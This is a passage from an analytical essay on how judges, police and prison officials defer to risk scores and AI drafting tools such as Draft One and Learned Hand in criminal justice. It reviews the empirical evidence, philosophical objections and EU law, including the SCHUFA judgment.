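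He proposes that an agency should first justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the tool improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the tool only after approval. He doesn't want the algorithm to decide without a human.

One reply to Green is that oversight varies, and that an agency can test and improve it. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Angelova and colleagues later found that some bail judges did better than the algorithm. Warren and colleagues complain that people often discuss and govern these tools as a single category, although the tools differ widely in how much they influence human judgement. A general verdict on human oversight may likewise group together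 arrangements that differ. Much of the research Green relies on also used lay people or simulated decisions.

This reply limits Green's first claim, but most of the second still holds because few agencies have done the testing. Dane County is an exception, and its results don't fully support either side. They suggest that having a human in charge was worthwhile, but the PSA did not measurably improve the judge's decisions, which under Green's rule would have been a reason not to adopt it.

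The Council on Criminal Justice's framework includes some of what Green wants. It requires an agency to explain why AI is preferable to the alternatives, and it prohibits systems that decide about someone's liberty with no possibility of substantial human review. For tools that influence such decisions, it calls for a pilot of at least six months, a comparison with existing practice, a formal decision on whether to go ahead and a full annual reassessment. But the head of the agency grants approval, and community representatives only advise.

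The framework also lets agencies choose how to measure success, and the only oversight measure it directs them to publish is the override rate. Agencies A and B would both have reported 5%. A six-month pilot is long enough to collect better evidence. A court could withhold the score in some cases chosen at random, and a prison could plant a few dozen wrong scores. Either would then have some evidence about its own staff before deciding whether to keep the tool.

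## When the system drafts the report or the ruling

An official who is given a risk score still has to write the decision, but a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can write it for her. A judge may then receive a three-page draft that sets out the facts, cites the law and ends with an order, ready for her to sign.

Suppose Daniel's lawyer argues that police searched his bag unlawfully and asks a judge to exclude what they found. If a tool only rates the search "probably lawful", the judge still has to work out why. If the tool drafts a full ruling upholding the search, she can approve it after reading it, but to reject it she has to write another. Override rules like Utah's create a similar imbalance. Managers can change those rules, but a draft will nearly always be easier to accept than to replace.

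A draft text also gives an official many more things to defer to, so a single agreement rate cannot describe the official's deference. If a draft report makes 40 statements about an arrest, an officer might correct two and accept the other 38 without checking them. A judge might reject a draft's conclusion but keep its account of the facts.

The record also becomes harder to interpret. When a judge writes her own reasons, they are at least some evidence of what she considered. If software wrote them, the same reasons would appear whether or not she had considered them.

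People can be very ready to accept a draft. In an experiment outside criminal justice, described in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), participants looked for faults in AI systems and reported them, some with a tool that drafted the reports. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports (94%) without edits. One participant admitted to not spending "much time actually thinking about it". The 94% measures only how often participants accepted the drafts, and the reports were short and had no effect on anyone's liberty.

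### From body-camera audio to a signed report

The best-known drafting tool for American police is Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes such tools, investigated it in 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals.

An officer records an encounter on his body camera. Draft One then uses a version of ChatGPT to write an account based on the speech in the recording, without processing the video. The draft contains bracketed placeholders, where the officer can add what he saw or delete the prompt. He is supposed to correct any mistakes. He then signs a statement that he has reviewed the draft and that it matches his recollection, and copies the text into the police report. The draft disappears when he closes the window.

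EFF asks what happens if a suspect says "yeah" only to show that he is listening. If Daniel did this while an officer described the theft, the draft might report a confession. EFF also asks who would be responsible for a phrase such as "the subject made a threatening gesture", which the software could only have guessed from the audio. These mistakes are hypothetical, but one could affect later decisions. If the officer failed to remove the gesture and it led prosecutors to charge Daniel with a violent offence, the PSA would add a violence flag, and a judge who deferred to that flag would be relying on the software's guess.

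Prosecutors might not catch the mistake. According to an advocate quoted in a California Legislature analysis, prosecutors who file cases usually rely "virtually 100 per cent" on police reports. That is only an estimate, but a prosecutor with a heavy caseload may well have little else to read.

Very little is known about how much officers edit the drafts. Draft One records when an officer requests a draft and signs the statement, but not what the officer changes. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with the tool. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it requires a disclosure in each one that staff could search for. Axon told one police department about a bug that had, on at least three occasions, let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

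An Axon manager said the company chose not to store drafts because it did not want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers". A colleague argued that police using a word processor don't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a Draft One report has two sources, unlike a word-processor draft, which has one author. EFF's argument is stronger, at least for measuring deference, because a researcher needs to know what the software wrote. A 2025 Axon document describes a programme, which agencies can leave, for analysing officers' edits, but no results seem to be public.

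Evidence on accuracy is just as thin. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, point out that researchers have judged AI tools for body-camera recordings by adoption and time saved, not by whether the output was correct. They tested several experimental systems, which use both sound and video, on 27 British recordings. The best system overall attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker, and the recordings did not support 13.6% of the events it reported. These figures can't be applied to Draft One, which works differently, and the recordings came mostly from news outlets and included unusually serious incidents. But the results suggest that software can still misidentify who is speaking, which matters a great deal when one speaker is a suspect.

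### Disclosure and the missing first draft

Utah was the first state to pass a law on AI-written police reports, and California was the second, according to an article by EFF. California's law, Senate Bill 524, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies when AI automatically drafts a report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, as the law firm Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524* explains.

Every page of such a report must name the program and state that AI wrote all or part of the text. The officer must sign to confirm that the report is accurate. According to a summary by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, the police must keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, and the draft does not count as the officer's own statement. They must also record who used the AI. EFF noted that Draft One, at the time, did not keep the records the law requires.

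The retention rule is the most useful part of the law for studying deference, because a defence lawyer or researcher could compare the draft with the final report. But the comparison wouldn't show whether the officer checked an unchanged sentence against the video or never read it. To measure deference, someone would have to watch the recording, count the mistakes in the draft and see how many remained in the final report.

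In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly warned that officers might trust the software too much and review reports less critically. A disclosure on each page alerts the reader but does not make the officer more careful. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) proposes a more direct remedy, a drafting system that requires the officer's input at several steps before it continues. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, went further and refused to accept any police narrative written with AI.

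### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside

Judges have begun to use similar tools. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court started a pilot of Learned Hand, a system that combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that six judges and their research attorneys have access to it under a contract worth about $314,000.

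The user uploads the documents in a case. According to a press release from Learned Hand, the software then organises the record, researches the law and analyses the dispute, adapting its approach to the type of motion. It can also draft a tentative ruling, which the judge may still change. The software links its output to passages in the case file and checks the citations. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) reports that it can also imitate a judge's style using samples of her writing. The court requires judges to review and edit a draft before they adopt it.

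Riverside County is more cautious. Seven civil and probate attorneys are trying the tool under a $10,000 agreement, mainly to write research memos, and the court says it does not use the tool for tentative rulings. A judge still has to turn a memo into a decision, so deferring to a memo takes more work than deferring to a draft ruling.

Both courts have so far used the tool mainly in civil cases. But the Los Angeles contract includes a roadmap for testing it in criminal cases, and allows judges to use it on motions to suppress evidence, like the one about Daniel's bag, and on requests for relief after a conviction. Court officials confirmed that the contract would also allow its use on petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, from people who say that racial bias affected their conviction or sentence, but said that this had not begun. Riverside officials suggested death penalty petitions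 and parole revocation as possible criminal uses because the files are large.

It is unclear how much the Los Angeles pilot affects real cases. A court spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, although the contract allows live testing. But the court's chief executive, David Slayton, said that judges were using the tool to help draft tentative rulings. Both courts refused to say whether the people whose cases are involved know about it.

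The parties might never learn that a judge used AI to draft a ruling. Both courts' policies require disclosure only when AI writes an entire document, so a judge who edits a few sentences of an AI draft may not have to disclose it. In California, a police report must carry a warning on every page if AI wrote any part of it, but a ruling on whether that report's evidence is admissible needs no such warning if AI wrote only part of the ruling. State rules do tell judges to consider disclosing their use of AI, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026).

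Los Angeles County District Attorney Nathan Hochman told the Los Angeles Times that a tentative ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position, even when a human clerk wrote it. A Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that courts might "get stuck to that initial analysis". Both are describing anchoring, in this case to a written argument rather than a number.

The court replies that clerks and research attorneys have always helped judges with drafts. That is a fair point, and a signed ruling was never perfect evidence of the judge's own thinking. But a judge can ask a clerk which exhibits she read and what made her hesitate. A flaw in shared software could also affect rulings across a court with nearly 600 judicial officers, whereas one clerk's mistake affects the cases she works on.

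Some judges decide first and then have AI draft the ruling. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Minnesota Lawyer (2026) that he sometimes does this in areas he knows well. The draft can't anchor a decision he has already made, but it may still contain reasons he didn't have when he made it.

Michigan's Supreme Court has used Learned Hand since 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal, including in criminal cases. The British government plans to test AI assistants that help Crown Court judges prepare criminal cases, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants*.

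### Backlogs, time and clearer writing

The main argument for these tools is that courts have too much work. The Los Angeles court receives about 1.2 million cases a year, or roughly 2,000 for each judicial officer. Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand, doubts that courts could hire enough people to keep up. Delay also harms a defendant who waits months in jail for a ruling, even if the judge writes every word of it herself.

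The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, from courts that hear both civil and criminal cases, to three groups. The first received an assistant named JudgeGPT and training in its use, the second received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the general course. The researchers estimate that a district where about 20% of judges had JudgeGPT and the training in its use resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

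This estimate may be too high. If the whole increase came from that 20%, they would each have resolved nearly a third more cases, although trained judges logged in only about one and a half times a week. The estimate also compares districts rather than individual judges, because Pakistan's records do not show how many cases each judge resolved.

The judges' writing may have improved too. A language model compared opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later opinion better in 59% of comparisons for trained judges with JudgeGPT and 42% for the group without it. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. Clearer rulings help the people who must obey them, but mistakes in fluent prose may be harder to notice.

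The case that drafting tools save police time is weaker. Mustafa and Husain cite a randomised trial in which a tool that drafts reports from body-camera audio did not change how long officers took to complete them. EFF describes the other evidence as mixed. Reading a draft properly and checking it against the recording may take as long as writing the report, so an officer who saves a lot of time may have skipped the checking.

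### Whether people adopt the mistakes

Some mistakes certainly get through. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) reports that in October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, blamed faulty rulings on their staff's use of AI. Nobody knows how common such mistakes are, and the same is true of wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches.

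No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often officers, lawyers or judges adopt errors from AI drafts in criminal cases. The Pakistani trial included criminal courts, but it measured quality mainly by appeals and the writing itself. The appeal rate barely changed, which is only partly reassuring because litigants can't appeal against mistakes they don't notice. In the chat logs, judges mostly asked JudgeGPT to explain the law, but in about a fifth of prompts they delegated part of the substance, for example by asking it to assess the right decision or write an order with little input from them.

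The closest test of whether reviewers adopt a system's errors comes from civil law. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to review debt cases in which the debtor had not responded to the claim. For each legal requirement, an AI assistant recommended an answer, explained it and quoted the case file. Students did half of the reviews without it. With the assistant, students were about 26% faster, and their average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%.

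| What the students checked | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Whether the request matched the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant did better than students alone or the assistant alone, so they were not simply copying it. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided. Most of the improvement came from wrongly rejecting far fewer valid items. Students also caught 75 of the 89 defects in the reviews with the assistant, compared with 67 without it.

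This is encouraging, but the students had ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys spend about four. The students' questions also had fairly definite answers, such as the date of a payment, which a quotation from the file can often settle. A link to the moment when Daniel says "yeah" would let a judge confirm that he said it, but she would still have to decide whether he was confessing.

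## Whether deference makes justice less human, and whether that is wrong

Deferring to a tool could be wrong even if doing so never made a decision worse. *Justice by Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on sentencing, explores this possibility through two imaginary judges. Judge Judy works out every sentence herself, while Judge Joe always imposes the sentence recommended by a program called ProTRACTOR, without using his own judgement. The program is exactly as good as Judy at finding the right sentence, so if Joe's courtroom lacks something that Judy's has, a more accurate program could not supply it.

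The paper acknowledges that few if any real judges behave like Joe, and the judge in Dane County clearly did not. Some members of Louisiana's parole board may have come close. The example of Joe is useful mainly because it separates objections to deference from complaints about flaws in the tools, which a developer could in principle fix.

### Judged by resemblance to other people

Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms replace knowledge of a defendant's intentions and motives with a list of features he shares with past offenders. Her objection can be set out in steps:

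1. A court should decide what happens to a person on the basis of what he himself has done and is like.
2. A risk score describes how other people with the same recorded facts behaved.
3. A judge who defers lets the score settle what happens to him.
4. So she does not decide his case as a court should.

Geddes gives the example of a concert where 99% of the audience got in without buying a ticket. If prosecutors charge someone who did buy one, on the grounds that hardly anybody did, his choice to pay has made no difference to what happens to him. People also have less reason to obey the law if other people's behaviour can get them punished anyway.

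In another of her examples, a car has hit a pedestrian, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says it was an Uber. Most people find the testimony a better basis for liability than the fact that 80% of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers, although the two make it equally probable that the car was an Uber.

But these examples concern what someone has already done. A bail judge has to predict what Daniel *will* do, which nobody has witnessed. Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, replies that judges also rely on generalisations about groups, though intuitively and often without noticing. A judge who thinks young men who miss one hearing tend to miss another is judging Daniel by what other people did. Her sample is smaller than the tool's, and she has probably never checked how often she was right.

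Some evidence suggests that judges do decide by simple rules. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton on bail decisions, in which a rule using only two facts was the best fit for about three-quarters of the participants. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 real bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Each magistrate had to choose between a personal bond and a secured bond, which requires money. For 17 of the 21, a short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and pending cases could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions. (The researchers first set aside the decisions that no good formula could explain.)

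The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, so always predicting refusal would have done nearly as well as the formula. A magistrate may also read the whole file and still reach decisions that a short formula can reproduce, just as a judge can agree with the PSA without deferring to it. The study still casts doubt on the idea that an unaided judge gives every defendant a highly individual assessment, but it doesn't prove that magistrates think in group statistics.

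The formulas failed to explain between 2% and 33% of decisions, depending on the magistrate. The researchers checked a sample of these decisions against the hearing records. Every case in the sample involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the data lacked, all of which Judge Joe would miss.

The objection is therefore weak against the use of group statistics, which a forecast can hardly avoid, but strong against a judge who considers nothing else. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about COMPAS, the defendant complained that the score relied on group data. As Donohue explains, the court answered that the score merely guided a human's discretion. The court could not have given that answer if the judge had deferred to the score.

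### A hearing before someone who does not decide

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone facing a criminal charge the right to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Peluso Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, argues that judges' use of AI can make court procedures seem less fair in ways that ordinary human judging does not. The objection to deference is this:

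1. A person who may lose his liberty should be able to address whoever decides, with a real chance of changing the decision.
2. If a judge always follows the score, the score settles the decision before he speaks.
3. Nothing he says can change the score, unless he can correct one of the recorded facts.
4. So he gets a hearing, but it cannot do what a hearing is for.

Peluso Lopes draws on research into procedural justice, the study of when people regard a legal process as fair. In laboratory experiments by the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, participants thought an outcome was fairer if the two sides had controlled the presentation of evidence and arguments, regardless of who won. Later studies of real hearings found that people who think a procedure is fair are more willing to accept and obey the decision.

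The psychologist Tom Tyler identified four things people look for: a chance to present their side ("voice"), an authority who is trying to be fair ("trust"), treatment as a full member of society ("standing") and even-handedness ("neutrality").

This research supports the objection less than it might seem to. People value voice even when it is unlikely to affect the outcome. If Joe were patient and kind, the people in his courtroom might rate him highly on voice, trust and standing, even though he ignored everything they told him. They would presumably feel cheated if they found out. A survey of how fair a hearing felt can't show that the judge considered what people said. Neutrality also includes consistency, and a formula might be more consistent than many judges.

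A stronger reply is that the law sometimes rules out persuasion on purpose. If legislators set a minimum sentence, a defendant cannot persuade the judge to go below it, and the time to argue against it was when the legislators debated the bill. A county could likewise hold a public debate about its formula and then let each defendant challenge only the facts recorded about him.

But legislators can't foresee every case, and many people think mandatory minimums are unjust for that reason. Suppose, as before, that Daniel missed last year's hearing because he was in hospital. Nobody could have raised this at the county's debate, and raising it at his bail hearing wouldn't correct the record, because he did miss the hearing. Only an official who is able and willing to depart from the score can help him. Manchanda and colleagues call this "recourse" and say that courts will always need humans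 to provide it, both for unusual circumstances and for errors in the data, which are common in criminal records.

### Reasons for a decision, and advice without reasons

A person who loses his liberty is also owed an explanation. Article 6 does not mention a right to a reasoned judgment, but Peluso Lopes explains that one can be derived from it. Reasons show the defendant whether the court considered his argument, and they help a higher court find mistakes. If the judge simply deferred to the score, the only honest reason she can give is that she followed it. That may explain why she trusted the tool, but it does not explain why Daniel should have to pay $500 to go home.

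Donohue replies that human judges often explain very little. When American federal judges pass sentence, they need only note that they considered each relevant factor, and appeal courts overturn the sentence only for an abuse of discretion. He concludes that the judge is "quite nearly the same black box" as the algorithm. The comparison is fair, but it may be a better argument for demanding fuller reasons from judges than for accepting none from a tool.

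A judge can weigh a tool's output at least roughly without seeing its reasons, though some argue that she can't. She may not understand how a laboratory matched two blood samples, but she can learn how often the laboratory is wrong. Similarly, if she knows that 43% of people with Daniel's score of 5 were arrested again, she knows roughly how seriously to take that score, even if she doesn't know how it was calculated.

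The claim is more convincing when the judge has a fact that the tool lacks. With the PSA, she can look up how many points Daniel's missed hearing added, which was one of his seven for new arrest. If she thinks a hearing missed because of a hospital stay shouldn't count, he has six points, and his score falls from 5 to 4. Dane County's framework would then have recommended a signature bond instead of cash bail.

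The weights in COMPAS are a trade secret, so a judge who uses it can't do this. She can't tell how much the missed hearing raised the score, if at all, so if she makes allowance for the hospital, she may allow too much. She may also count the pending charge twice, once through the score and once in her own thinking. In *Loomis* the court was satisfied that the defendant could check and dispute the facts that went into COMPAS, but being able to do so would not help someone like Daniel, whose facts are correct but misleading.

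A judge can decide how much weight to give an unexplained score overall, but she can't reliably adjust it for what is unusual about the case. This may hardly matter in a routine case.

### Condemnation without an author

The objection in *Justice by Algorithm* concerns punishment. It starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a prison sentence differs from a parking fine because it expresses resentment and disapproval. By condemning an attacker, a community shows the victim that it takes her rights seriously. The argument continues as follows:

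1. A criminal sentence should condemn the crime, in proportion to how wrong it was.
2. Condemnation has to come from someone who has actually made that judgement and may speak for the community.
3. A judge who always follows a program has not made that judgement in any particular case.
4. So his sentences do not condemn anyone.

The step about the judge depends on a distinction between two kinds of responsibility. Someone is *accountable* for something if he is open to praise or blame for it. An action is *attributable* to him if it is truly his own and reflects his values. Suppose ProTRACTOR had a racial bias that nobody could have detected in advance. If Joe isn't biased himself, his sentences would not reflect his values. He could explain why he uses the program, but not why one burglar got two years and another got four.

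The paper leaves room for courts to use algorithms, and allows that a public agency could condemn crimes through a program it had designed to punish some of them more harshly than others. But it requires "meaningful public control", which means that people who act for the political community must have the power to make their own decisions about sentences and be willing to use it. Employees of a private company could qualify if public bodies controlled their work closely enough. A program that learned its own rules from data might not meet the requirement, because no one would have written the rules that produce the sentences.

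One reply is that a sentence can express condemnation of a crime regardless of what the judge thinks. A judge may privately consider a mandatory sentence far too long, but the state still condemns the crime when she announces it. If this is right, Joe's sentences also express condemnation, provided the state knowingly adopted the program as its own standard. The paper's position is close to this, since it already allows people other than the judge to do the condemning.

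This reply does not work for a risk score, because risk does not measure how wrong a crime was. Donohue points out that a sentencing judge has to balance retribution, deterrence, rehabilitation and public protection. He worries that a precise-looking score will anchor her on protection alone, which he calls "philosophy anchoring". If she deferred to a high COMPAS score and added two years, she would be telling the offender how dangerous he seemed, not how wrong his act was. A pre-sentence report quoted in *Loomis* similarly warned that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is.

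The philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes may lack the standing to condemn anyone for them. If so, less might be lost through deference than the argument suggests. The argument also does not apply at a bail hearing, because the law presumes that Daniel is innocent and a judge who used bail to condemn him would be wronging him.

### Shared responsibility

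Suppose that Daniel can't pay his bail, spends three weeks in jail and loses his job, and prosecutors then drop both charges. He wants to know who is to blame, and the objection is that he may never find out:

1. When the state wrongly detains someone, somebody should have to explain the decision and put it right.
2. The judge says that she followed the score, the developer that the score was only advice, and the county that judges make the decisions.
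3. Each of them had only part of the knowledge and control needed to prevent the mistake.
4. So nobody answers for it.

Green's complaint that human oversight shields managers and vendors from blame is a version of this argument. But each person's responsibility need not shrink when several people share it. The judge can answer for relying on the score in Daniel's case, the county for adopting and testing the tool, and the developer for the calculations. *Justice by Algorithm* tentatively agrees that Joe would be to blame for every unjust sentence if he knowingly deferred to an unreliable program.

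A public formula may make some mistakes easier to correct. If a county discovers that its software counts dismissed charges as convictions, officials can rerun the old cases and find everyone affected, which they can't do when a judge has misunderstood the rules for ten years.

For this to work, the duties must be assigned in advance to people who can carry them out. County officials can't answer for a formula that a vendor won't show them, and they may find it easier to pay compensation than to explain a decision. *Justice by Algorithm* uses an idea from the philosopher David Miller to note that the public might owe compensation for an algorithm's bad decisions even if those decisions were not truly the public's own. Daniel could be paid for his lost wages and still have no one to tell him why he was in jail.

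### The case for consistency

The objections so far compare deference with a careful hearing before a fair-minded judge, which many defendants do not get. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues found that similar cases got the same outcome 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided them, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing. They also found that two of the magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Daniel is 21, so if he had appeared in Harris County, his freedom might have depended on which magistrate was on duty.

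The 55% figure needs some caution. Two magistrates who each granted personal bonds at random in 17.5% of cases would agree about 71% of the time, so the comparison presumably used a different mix of cases from the court's overall caseload. Cases that looked similar may also have differed in ways the data did not record.

Other research points in the same direction, though. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which judges showed anchoring, hindsight bias and bias against members of other groups. Studies of asylum and immigration cases have found extreme differences between judges who received cases at random. Judges also seem to alternate between granting and refusing more often than they should, as if a run of one outcome made the other one due.

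A formula's consistency is a form of fairness, and it lets defence lawyers predict what will happen. But a formula is just as consistent when it is wrong. Donohue suggests gaining some of this consistency without deference, through software that shows judges how their colleagues sentenced similar people and why, but leaves the decision to the judge.

### What the New York simulations assume

The best-known figures in favour of following a tool come from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases, then simulated letting it decide who went free. The model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduced detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, but not both in full.

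"Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. This was the only risk that New York City judges could legally consider in non-felony cases, according to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which shares the study's title.

Suppose judges detain 300 out of 1,000 defendants, and 100 of the 700 they release miss court. At best, the model could reduce the number who miss court to about 75 while still detaining 300, or reduce the number detained to about 174 with 100 people still missing court.

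The potential gains were large because the judges were poor at ranking risky defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges detained more people at every level of risk, not just more of the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor and treated low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it left out some of their day-to-day inconsistency.

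The simulations depend on several assumptions:

- **Everyone follows the model.** The figures show what complete deference might achieve. They don't show what happens when a judge receives a forecast and then makes up her own mind.
- **The researchers can estimate how detained people would have behaved.** They relied on the comparison of strict and lenient judges described earlier, and had to make assumptions about people whom even the most lenient judges detained.
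- **Judges had no other good reason for their decisions.** The law made this more plausible in New York than elsewhere, and the gains held up when the researchers allowed for judges who cared about a defendant's job or marriage.
- **The only choice is between release and detention.** For simplicity, the researchers left out whether to set bail and how much, which is the main issue in Daniel's case.

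The model was also much more complex than the tools most courts use, so the numbers do not measure what a judge would gain by following the PSA. In Dane County, the PSA alone would probably have done worse than the judge.

Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Using the algorithm only where judges made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to them. When the algorithm made every decision, the result depended on what a community valued. This supports deference in some kinds of case, though a judge would need to know which ones.

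### Why other comparisons are mixed

Outside the courts, formulas have been slightly more accurate than human judgment. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) cites a review from 2000 of 136 studies on human health and behaviour. On average, mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than human ones, though humans did better in a few studies. In the three studies that measured accuracy in predicting reoffending, the two were about equal.

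In 2018 Dressel and Farid published a comparison that seemed to show COMPAS was hardly worth using. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, they recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants predicted with 62% accuracy whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, while COMPAS's accuracy was 65%.

But the participants had two advantages that judges lack. They learned immediately whether each prediction was right, and their descriptions contained only a few relevant facts, without distractions such as a defendant's posture or an angry police report. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people did considerably worse in studies without immediate feedback. Because laboratory studies remove distractions, they tend to overstate the accuracy of human judgement, but they may also understate it, because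 participants can't notice useful facts that a judge might learn in court.

Studies also test different tools against different people. A comparison of COMPAS with online volunteers shows little about how the New York model would compare with an experienced judge, so a court that wants to know whether its tool outperforms its judges has to compare them itself.

If the tool turns out to be more accurate than judges, ignoring it is not harmless. In the invented New York court, up to 126 people would be in jail because judges preferred their own ranking. They are harder to sympathise with than Daniel because nobody can identify them, and each looks like someone a judge reasonably detained. A critic may still believe that everyone is owed a judge's own decision, but she has to explain why that justifies jailing those 126 people.

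### Three questions about Daniel's bail

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether advice improves accuracy, which can be answered only by looking at many cases. The second is whether the process respects Daniel, which depends on what happens at his hearing. The third is whether someone can be held to account, which depends on what Daniel can find out and challenge afterwards.

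Imagine his bail hearing in three courts. In each, his lawyer hands the judge a hospital letter that explains the missed hearing.

In the first court, the judge copies the recommendation from a public formula and doesn't read the letter. The formula makes fewer mistakes than the county's judges did without it. A county board tests it every year, explains any result on request and must correct errors. The second court has no tool. The judge reads the letter, asks about it and gives reasons that a higher court can review, but she and her colleagues make more mistakes than the formula would. The judge in the third court also reads the letter, but relies heavily on an accurate commercial score with secret weights. She can explain what allowance she made for the hospital, but no one in the county can explain the score.

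| | More accurate than judges alone? | Could Daniel change the decision? | Can someone answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge copies a public formula | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge decides without a tool | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge listens but relies on a secret score | Yes | Yes | Only in part |

Daniel might have to pay the same $500 in all three courts. A study showing that the first court's formula is accurate would not address his complaint that nobody read the letter. The judge in the second court is attentive but may still be detaining people who would have turned up for trial.

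A fourth court might do well on all three questions. It would use a public formula, and its judges would listen for facts that the formula leaves out and give reasons whether or not they followed the recommendation. A judge there could follow the score without wronging anyone, as long as she had checked that the case was routine. But she would wrong Daniel if she followed it without reading the letter, even if cash bail turned out to be the right decision.

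That court might still lose some accuracy, because some of its judges would depart from the score for bad reasons. The county would then have to decide how many extra mistakes to accept so that defendants like Daniel have a real chance to change the outcome.

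## What the law counts as a human decision

A judge who follows a score without reading Daniel's hospital letter may wrong him without breaking the law. Legislators who worry about automated justice have mostly responded by restricting decisions based "solely" on automated processing. On a literal reading, the restriction doesn't apply once a person signs the decision, even if she never looked at the case. On a stricter reading, the decision is still solely automated unless the person who signs it has assessed the case.

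The choice of reading matters for an officer like Helen, an invented prison official who decides which prisoners may serve the last months of their sentence at home under curfew. A risk tool advised her to release 60 of her last 100 applicants and refuse the other 40. She followed the advice in 98 cases and released two applicants it had advised her to refuse. Ruben, the prisoner with six clean years and a moderate score, is one of the 38 she refused.

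### Article 11 and the SCHUFA judgment

Police and prisons in the European Union come under the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 law on their use of personal data. Article 11, *Automated individual decision-making*, requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National law can authorise such decisions only with safeguards, which must include at least the right to have a human intervene. The article does not define "solely".

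A case about a loan is the best guide to how a court might read the law. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to pay their debts. After a lender turned down a woman known in court papers as OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

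The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It had to check whether there was a decision, whether it was based solely on automated processing, and whether it had a legal or similarly significant effect. A German court had already found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that if a score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit, calculating the score is itself the decision.

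The ruling closes the gap by placing the decision earlier, at the scoring stage, where no human was involved. The judges did not examine how carefully a bank clerk reads a file before signing. They reasoned that if only the bank's step counted as the decision, a company could avoid the rule by calling its score preparatory. OQ could then get no explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank would not know how the score worked.

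The CJEU decided the case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not govern police and prisons when they deal with crime. Article 11 is worded similarly enough to the GDPR rule that a court could read it the same way. But the CJEU's reasoning depended partly on the involvement of three parties (the person, the scorer and the bank), so it is weaker for a prison service that runs its own tool. Such a service can't say that somebody else made the decision, and it can explain the score itself. The argument is stronger if one body produces the score and another acts on it, as when Spanish judges receive a VioGén rating.

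The judgment also relies on something close to an agreement rate, which doesn't by itself show that the banks deferred to the score. The CJEU didn't have to decide whether they did, because the German court had already found that the score normally determined the outcome. In a case about a prison, deference would probably be the main dispute.

### Two kinds of rule in the AI Act

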